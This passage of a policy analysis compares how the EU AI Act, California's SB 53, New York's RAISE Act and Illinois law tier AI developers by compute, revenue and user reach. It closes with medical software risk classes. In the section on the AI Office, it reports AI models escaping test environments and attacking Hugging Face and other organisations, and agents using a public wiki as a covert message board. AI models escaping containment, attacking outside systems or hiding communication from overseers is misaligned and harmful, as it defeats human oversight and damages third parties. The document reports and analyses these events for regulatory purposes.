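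Using extra computation when running a model costs money each time, which limits how many people can do it. That protects against mass misuse better than against a single serious attack, because a criminal group that needs only one working exploit can afford to run a model thousands of times.

Tools can also raise a model's performance without any more training. In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, and 44.9 percent with tools, including web search. The underlying model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting the later training in reasoning. Part of the gain came from looking things up, so it overstates any improvement in reasoning, but an attacker would also have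 the model look things up.

These results come mostly from mathematics and exam questions, and a high score on either doesn't make a model dangerous. But they do suggest that the threshold increasingly misses models it should cover. A model well below the threshold can now have abilities that only models above it had a year or two earlier.

However, the leading companies use the same methods with far more compute, so their models are likely to reach a new ability first, and smaller developers follow with less. This makes the threshold good at catching the first model with a dangerous ability but bad at catching later ones. Catching the first still has some value, because the delay before others follow gives governments and companies time to study the danger and prepare defences. It has less value for a risk such as help with biological weapons, where a later model could do as much damage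 as the first, especially if anyone can download it.

### Should the number change?

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission has not done so, and the version of the Act it published with the 2026 amendments still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the total is surely higher now. In April 2024 Heim knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that US state laws use. By mid-2025 there was at least one, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch estimated had taken about 5 × 10^26. No known model had reached 10^27 by then. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. All such figures involve guesswork because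 many developers no longer publish their training compute.

There are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in mid-2024, but leading models would use almost thirty times as much compute by the end of 2026. This supports a higher threshold, and Ansari mentions a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly.

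Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If 10^25 FLOP was enough to train a worrying model in 2024, less is enough now. The right threshold depends on whether the tier is meant for the most advanced models or for every dangerous model. The Act's definition fits the first reading better, but a model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

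A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the tier small. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would have to know how much compute their competitors had used, which those competitors keep secret. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, and the Commission could also designate dangerous models that fall below it.

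Article 51 also mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold. Heim considers this partly misplaced. Better chips let more developers afford a given amount of compute, but they don't change what a model trained with that amount can do. Hardware efficiency therefore matters more for sparing small developers from the rules than for tracking danger.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

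The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists its main powers: demanding information, testing models itself, ordering a provider to reduce risks, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can also be fined for a misleading answer. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

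The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

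By then the Commission had more urgent problems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Article 55 forbids undue delay in reporting, but a spokesman would not say when the report had arrived.

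In October, the Commission sent both companies formal questions about the breaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The office has not announced a fine or a recall in its first four months.

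The Act's exemption for research may hinder the investigations, because both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt that the Act applies that broadly. The Commission also has to rely heavily on what the companies tell it. Uuk reports that several civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders in an open letter for the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

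Still, the cases show an advantage of a compute threshold over a trigger based on use. The models had no customer and no relevant intended purpose when they broke out, so the high-risk list would have helped little. The Commission can use training compute to identify the companies that train the largest models, and ask about their security and testing, before anyone uses a model and without having to prove that it is dangerous.

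## How do California, New York and Illinois combine compute with company size?

California, New York and Illinois classify AI developers first by training compute and then by revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. If its revenue was also above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the laws' duties apply to it. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties, along with any laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but few customers. A model's autonomy does not affect which companies the laws cover, but all three laws include it in their definitions of the harms they are meant to prevent.

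### California's two steps

California's SB 53 applies its compute threshold only to "foundation models". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if training it takes more than 10^26 operations. A model that could only forecast the weather would not be general enough to count, even if training it took 10^27 FLOP, though the Future of Life Institute's top tier would ban it.

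The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53 does not mention. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

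The second step adds up the revenue of the company and its affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares its controlling owner. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it had never sold any AI.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
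| Report on each new frontier model at release | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same |
| Make no misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about following its safety framework |
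| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

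A safety framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each large developer writes its own rules, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks them.

A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but it faces no civil penalty under the statute. The whistleblower rules have more force against such a company because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

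### A rich laboratory and a large bank

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $40 million, raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1.2 billion a year on research, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would cost about $375 million at Heim's assumed chip price. The laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risk. If it keeps the model for its own use, it doesn't have to publish the basic facts either, because that duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others.

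The result would change if a large technology company controlled the laboratory, since that company's revenue would count. A minority stake without control would make no difference. If the laboratory's own revenue rose from $40 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would still stay in the lower tier until January 2028.

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in revenue downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The bank's version is arguably still a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the bank used a thousandth of that. The bank therefore has no duties under SB 53, and neither does a company that only rents access to somebody else's model.

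Exempting the bank is reasonable if it has taught the model about mortgages. But, as under the EU's rule on modified models, the bank would also be exempt if its fine-tuning had removed the model's safeguards, and the original developer can do little about a copy on someone else's computers.

New York uses California's wording to define a frontier developer. Illinois defines one more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A regulator could argue that a bank that fine-tunes a model is training it, and that the compute from the original run counts towards the bank's total. A court would probably reject that reading because it would cover many ordinary businesses.

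### How New York's law changed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

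New York's original RAISE Act covered two kinds of frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The Act's duties applied to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computation for such models.

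The amendment replaced all of this with California's thresholds. The change from spending to revenue matters most for companies like the laboratory above. Its $375 million training run would have made it a large developer under the original law, but its $40 million in revenue now keeps it in the lower tier.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the distillation clause. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's model would have been exempt from the original law anyway, because it would not have spent $100 million in total. The clause mattered more for the smaller models that large developers make from their own best ones. At Heim's price, the clause's $5 million threshold pays for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the original law would have covered many of these models. Now a developer can generally leave a distilled model out of its safety framework and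 its release reports unless that model's own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

New York kept several other differences from California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A large frontier developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and the people officials can contact. These developers share the cost of the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can ask about any that are missing, which should make it harder for a company to quietly decide that it is exempt.

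The office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. California's legislature would have to pass another law to add such requirements. But New York's new article has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

### What Illinois added

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. It combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's reporting deadline and disclosure statements, and adds a yearly independent audit.

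| Rule for large frontier developers | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

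Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the Act requires auditors only to check whether a developer has complied with the Act and the developer's own framework. Auditors don't have to test whether any model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Federal law may yet override the laws of all three states. Alston & Bird notes that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development. The matter was still in dispute in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

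### Where autonomy enters

All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
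- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that only answers questions could do the first, but the other two involve a model acting without human control. Autonomy therefore affects which risks a large developer has to assess, but not who counts as a large developer. Two companies with the same compute and revenue have the same duties even if one sells a chatbot and the other an agent, though the agent's developer should have more to write in its risk assessments.

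Suppose criminals use an agent to attack a hospital network and approve each step themselves. The model has close human supervision and has not evaded its user's control, so under the wording on oversight the attack may not fit the definition, even if it causes $2 billion in damage. It would fit if the criminals let the agent run alone. A court could avoid this odd result by deciding that oversight is "meaningful" only if the overseer is trying to prevent harm, but the statutes don't include that condition. As with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, the outcome depends heavily on what counts as real human involvement.

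SB 53 defines a reportable incident even more narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did no catastrophic damage, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if its models had also deceived the company in this way.

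### Should the trigger be the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than the three states by removing any test of the model from the trigger. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover the laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year, whatever its revenue, but would cover the bank only if the bank's own spending on such research passed $1 billion.

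Their main argument is that danger often comes from a company's activities as a whole. They imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but the two together could be. Dozens of small models working in parallel might likewise be as dangerous as one large model, even if none crosses a compute threshold.

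They compare drugs with banking. A drugmaker's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI service is more like the bank's product, since its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

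This is a better argument for regulating what companies do than for using company size as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties a possible "intermediate step". SB 53 is partly such a law, since it also covers internal governance and security. But its safety frameworks have to cover only frontier models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a large developer could leave a model like it out of its framework. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any of the company's foundation models.

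Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, which came out three weeks later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small if a law counted employees. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

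The California report and Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree only narrowly, because the report objected to ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works, and Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to measure spending on AI. Revenue is much closer to what the report warned against. Combining revenue with compute avoids covering established companies that do little AI work, since a carmaker that is only experimenting will not train a model with 10^26 FLOP. But the combination can still miss small developers with capable models. DeepSeek-V3 took far less compute than that to train, and SB 53 would not cover a company whose largest model used the same amount, however much revenue the company had.

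The report also advised against using compute alone and, like Heim, suggested using it as a first filter. California's second test is the company's revenue, which is not evidence that its model is dangerous. A second step closer to the report's advice would examine the model, for instance by testing whether it can help with a cyberattack, and impose heavier duties if it can. SB 53 leaves that examination to the safety framework, which only companies with enough revenue have to write.

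The California legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A spending test would serve that purpose better than a revenue test, because a laboratory that can pay for 3 × 10^26 FLOP is not behind the frontier. The best argument for the revenue test is that it protects start-ups, and the report accepts that a revenue exemption may suit a law with that aim. Revenue is also easier to establish than AI spending, which depends on what counts as AI research.

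### Smaller developers and the yearly review

A spending test would still miss cheap models that become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to the possibility that many companies may eventually be able to build models that help people make biological weapons. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. The legislature also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

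The first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The statute requires the California Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so the department has good reason to recommend counting investment or spending as well as revenue. That could move a rich laboratory whose revenue is below the threshold into the higher tier. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. The Center for Data Innovation criticises this arrangement and wants Congress to order a federal definition based on dangerous capabilities, which would change as the technology did.

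The review is unlikely to bring smaller developers under SB 53. The statute directs the department to keep the definitions focused on models and companies "at the frontier", while the legislature's finding concerns those behind it. If leading models keep growing, the department could follow its instructions by recommending a threshold above 10^26 FLOP. With that higher threshold, SB 53 would cover fewer of the developers the finding describes.

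## Should duties depend on how many people use a system?

**Reach** is how many people or businesses use a system or service. It is a good trigger for duties about harms that are small for each person but add up across millions, such as slanted answers to political questions. It works poorly for catastrophic risks, because a very dangerous system may have few users, or none outside the company that built it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses reach to decide which online services face its heaviest duties, and the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group in August 2026. California and South Korea use lower thresholds for narrower duties, and reach also plays a small part in the EU AI Act.

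### Why the number of users matters

Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice that seriously harms one in a million users each month. With 10,000 users, it would harm somebody about once every eight years. With 45 million, it would harm 45 people a month. The risk to each user is the same, but fixing the chatbot when it has 45 million users prevents far more harm for about the same cost.

That doesn't fully explain why the size of a single service should matter, since a thousand chatbots with 45,000 users each would do as much harm in total. One reason is that a single service pushes all its users in the same direction. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. Each answer might barely affect its reader, but the same nudge to millions of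 people could shift public debate. The biases of a thousand unrelated chatbots would differ and partly cancel out, unless the chatbots all ran on the same model.

A widely used system is also hard to avoid. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes how bias in one leading language model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A job applicant rated unfairly by one employer's software can usually apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the other employers use the same model.

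Röttger and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they describe risks that come from ordinary use, and they consider it almost certain that these are already materialising. That claim is easier to accept for biased answers than for the effect of those answers on society, which is much harder to measure. Any reasonably capable model can give biased answers, so a threshold based on training compute can miss a popular model that poses these risks.

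### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers search engines and online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Its top tier is for services averaging at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *DSA Recital 76*, the reason is that very large services may cause different risks to society from smaller ones. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to adjust the threshold if the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent. Unlike a training compute threshold, this one doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve.

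OpenAI publishes EU user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature, which have grown very quickly:

| Date of figure | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| April 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The search feature passed the threshold in 2025, but the Commission was still assessing it in April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

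On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot placed in that tier, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

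*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and keep a public archive of its advertisements. OpenAI must also give data to vetted researchers, who could use it to study whether ChatGPT's choice of sources takes readers away from news sites.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Many conversations involve no web search, and ChatGPT has far more users than its search feature. An OpenAI manager said it had 1.2 billion users worldwide, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation does not appear to separate its functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would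 have to include in its risk assessment. On a narrower reading, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT chooses news sources, but perhaps not its personal conversations with users such as lonely teenagers.

Other products may fall outside the DSA's top tier because it covers only platforms and search engines with many users. A companion chatbot that never searches the web and keeps every conversation private is hard to classify as either. It might therefore stay outside the tier even with 60 million users, although it could pose a greater risk of manipulation and emotional dependence than most search engines.

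The designation may also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains that, under Recital 118 of that Act, providers of models inside services in the DSA's top tier are presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless a model has significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control over a model would presumably be one of those risks, so OpenAI would still have to address it under the AI Act.

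### User counts in other laws

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission considers reach when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model for the systemic-risk tier. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. One is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold. Another is high impact on the EU market because of reach, which the Act presumes once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The EU has tens of millions of businesses, so a moderately successful model could reach that number. But meeting this one criterion doesn't automatically put the model in the tier.

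The Commission probably could not designate a model for its reach alone. Röttger and colleagues point to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which treats a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* concludes that the law therefore leaves out risks that are about as great in ordinary models as in the most advanced ones. This narrower reading is stronger because the definition is binding and a recital only helps to interpret it.

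Even if the Commission could designate such a model, the resulting duties would fit it badly. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation typically arises from wide use. The provider of a popular but fairly weak model would have to devote much of its effort to dangers that the model may be unable to pose.

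California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. These companies must put hidden markings in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool that detects the markings. The threshold spares small developers, but it would also exempt a voice-cloning tool with 5,000 users that could be very useful to fraudsters.

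South Korea's AI Basic Act uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign AI companies without a local office must appoint a representative in the country. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough: total revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million, according to the International Trade Administration), or more than one million average daily users in Korea. The requirement therefore covers a popular free service that earns almost nothing there. The duty is light, since the representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports, and the maximum fine for not appointing one is about $21,000.

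| Law | What it counts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Monthly EU users of a search engine or platform | 45 million | Risk assessments, audits and data access |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | Presumption of high market impact |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users | Over 1 million | Marking of generated content |
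| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Average daily users in Korea | Over 1 million | Local representative |

California and South Korea set their thresholds at the same number of users, but one counts monthly users and the other counts daily users. The daily threshold is much harder to reach. If three million people each use a service on two days a month, it has three million monthly users but only about 200,000 users on an average day.

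### What counts as a user?

The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains how to count users under the DSA. A user of a search engine is anyone who submits a query and sees the results, with or without an account. Where possible, a provider should count a person once even if they use both a phone and a laptop, but the DSA doesn't allow it to track people for that purpose. On a platform, anyone who sees content counts as a user. The DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* gives the example of someone who opens a product page on Amazon and immediately leaves.

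These rules work reasonably well for a website that people visit themselves, but less well for a model inside other companies' products. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to 300 companies, one of which is a bank whose assistant serves 20 million customers. The developer has 300 business users and perhaps no registered end-users, so both counts in Annex XIII are low even though the model answers questions from at least 20 million people. Annex XIII also counts the bank as one business user, the same as a bakery that uses the model to write its menus.

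Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, through either the developer's own interface or software that connects to the model. They propose that developers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the authorities. The developer in the example could require the bank to report how many customers use the assistant. But if an airline used the same model, adding the two totals would count many people twice, because they would be customers of both.

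Users are even harder to count when people download a model and run it on their own computers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that the developer of an open model may not know how people use it, so governments may need other ways to monitor the market. The number of downloads is a poor substitute for the number of users, because a company can download a model once and offer it to millions of customers, and a hobbyist can download it ten times and never use it.

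AI agents create a different problem, because one person can run thousands of them. Under the DSA's rules, a marketer who uses 5,000 agents to search the web counts as at most one user. The marketer might not count at all, because a user must see the results and the marketer may never look at them. The European Commission also lets providers exclude bots they can identify. As people hand more of their searches to agents, a service's official user count could fall while its influence grows.

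The number of users can also differ greatly from the number of people a system affects. A recruiter who ranks 200 applicants counts as one user, and the applicants don't count. Nor do the recipients if the marketer's agents send misleading messages to a million people. When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it looks at the number of people affected. That number reflects harm more closely than the number of users does, but it is harder for a provider to know.

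### How late the trigger comes

User numbers are usually known only after release, and the DSA's use of a six-month average adds to the delay. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million monthly users over the six months to March 2025, just below the 45 million threshold, but it was growing so quickly that it had probably passed the threshold by the end of that period. OpenAI's additional duties start in January 2027, more than two years after the feature launched in October 2024.

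The delay matters less for duties that continue throughout a product's life, such as audits and monitoring for harm to children. But it makes reach unsuitable for duties that a developer must meet before release. The exception is when a company adds AI to an already popular product. A company whose search engine has 200 million users can be fairly sure that its new AI summaries will have a large audience, so a law could require a risk assessment before launch.

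### Dangerous systems with few users

Reach is a sensible trigger for duties about misinformation, manipulation and dependence, but a less reliable guide to the effects of a shared service failing. Millions of people who ask a chatbot for recipes could switch to another the same day, while 40 hospitals that use one system to decide which patients to treat first might have no substitute ready. Röttger and colleagues leave such critical uses out of their definition of reach, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a system's impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount.

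A user threshold also misses a model that designs viruses for 200 laboratories, although a single malicious user could do enormous damage with it. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so their number of customers was irrelevant. A model that a company uses only for its own research may have a few hundred users, all employees. If a developer doesn't release a model because it considers the model too dangerous, the model's reach stays low, and a law based on reach alone would give it the lightest duties.

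## What can the risk classes for medical software teach?

Regulators of medical devices began sorting software into tiers long before the EU AI Act. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a grid that rates software by how much its output shapes a medical decision and how serious the patient's condition is. EU law later turned a version of the grid into binding classes, while US law exempts some software if a clinician can check its reasoning. The grid is a good model for AI tiers because it measures influence and stakes separately. Its weaknesses are that clinicians often accept wrong advice they could have checked, and that a regulator has to know in advance what a product is for.

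### A grid with two axes

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and isn't part of a machine such as a scanner. It distinguishes three levels of influence:

- Software **informs** clinical management if its output will not trigger any action soon. An example is a program that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later.
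- It **drives** clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for instance by helping with a diagnosis or picking out the patients who need attention first.
- It **treats or diagnoses** if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon.

A condition is critical if accurate or quick action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. It is serious if mistakes could lead to unnecessary procedures or irreversible harm, but there is usually time to notice them. A non-serious condition develops slowly and needs only minor treatment. The two ratings together give a category from I, the lowest, to IV:

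| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Each step down on either axis lowers the category by one until it reaches I. The grid therefore gives its two axes equal weight and adds them up, much as the Future of Life Institute's tiers do, and it has the same problem. Diagnosing a minor condition and giving background information about a critical one both fall in Category II, but IMDRF offers no evidence that they are equally risky. Unlike the institute's tiers, which add up three properties of the machine, the grid combines the software's role with the patient's situation.

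A wellness tracker that counts steps and shows a healthy person's pulse has no medical purpose, so the grid doesn't cover it. The same tracker would be in Category I if it sent a heart patient's pulse to a clinic during rehabilitation, and in Category II if it analysed the pulse to help a doctor diagnose an irregular heartbeat.

Some software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and moves suspected cases to the top of a radiologist's queue. IMDRF puts this software in Category III, because sorting patients by urgency counts as driving clinical management and an acute stroke is critical. Software that analyses the scan to decide how to treat the stroke is in Category IV.

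An automatic insulin doser reads a glucose sensor and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. It is harder to classify because the grid excludes software that controls a medical device. A calculator that only suggests a dose to the patient is in Category II. By analogy, the automatic doser would belong in Category III, because it treats a serious condition by delivering the insulin. It might belong in Category IV, because IMDRF counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialists.

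Ratings on the seriousness axis are also open to dispute. IMDRF places sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) in Category III, even though it calls the treatment "minor" and defines a non-serious condition as one that needs only minor treatment.

### How Rule 11 made the grid into law

IMDRF attached no duties to its categories. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) that affect how software is certified. Manufacturers certify class I software themselves but must involve an independent "notified body" for the higher classes, as COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) explains. COCIR is the European trade association for companies that make medical imaging equipment and health software.

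Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in IIa or IIb, depending on how dangerous a change in the readings could be. All other medical software is in class I.

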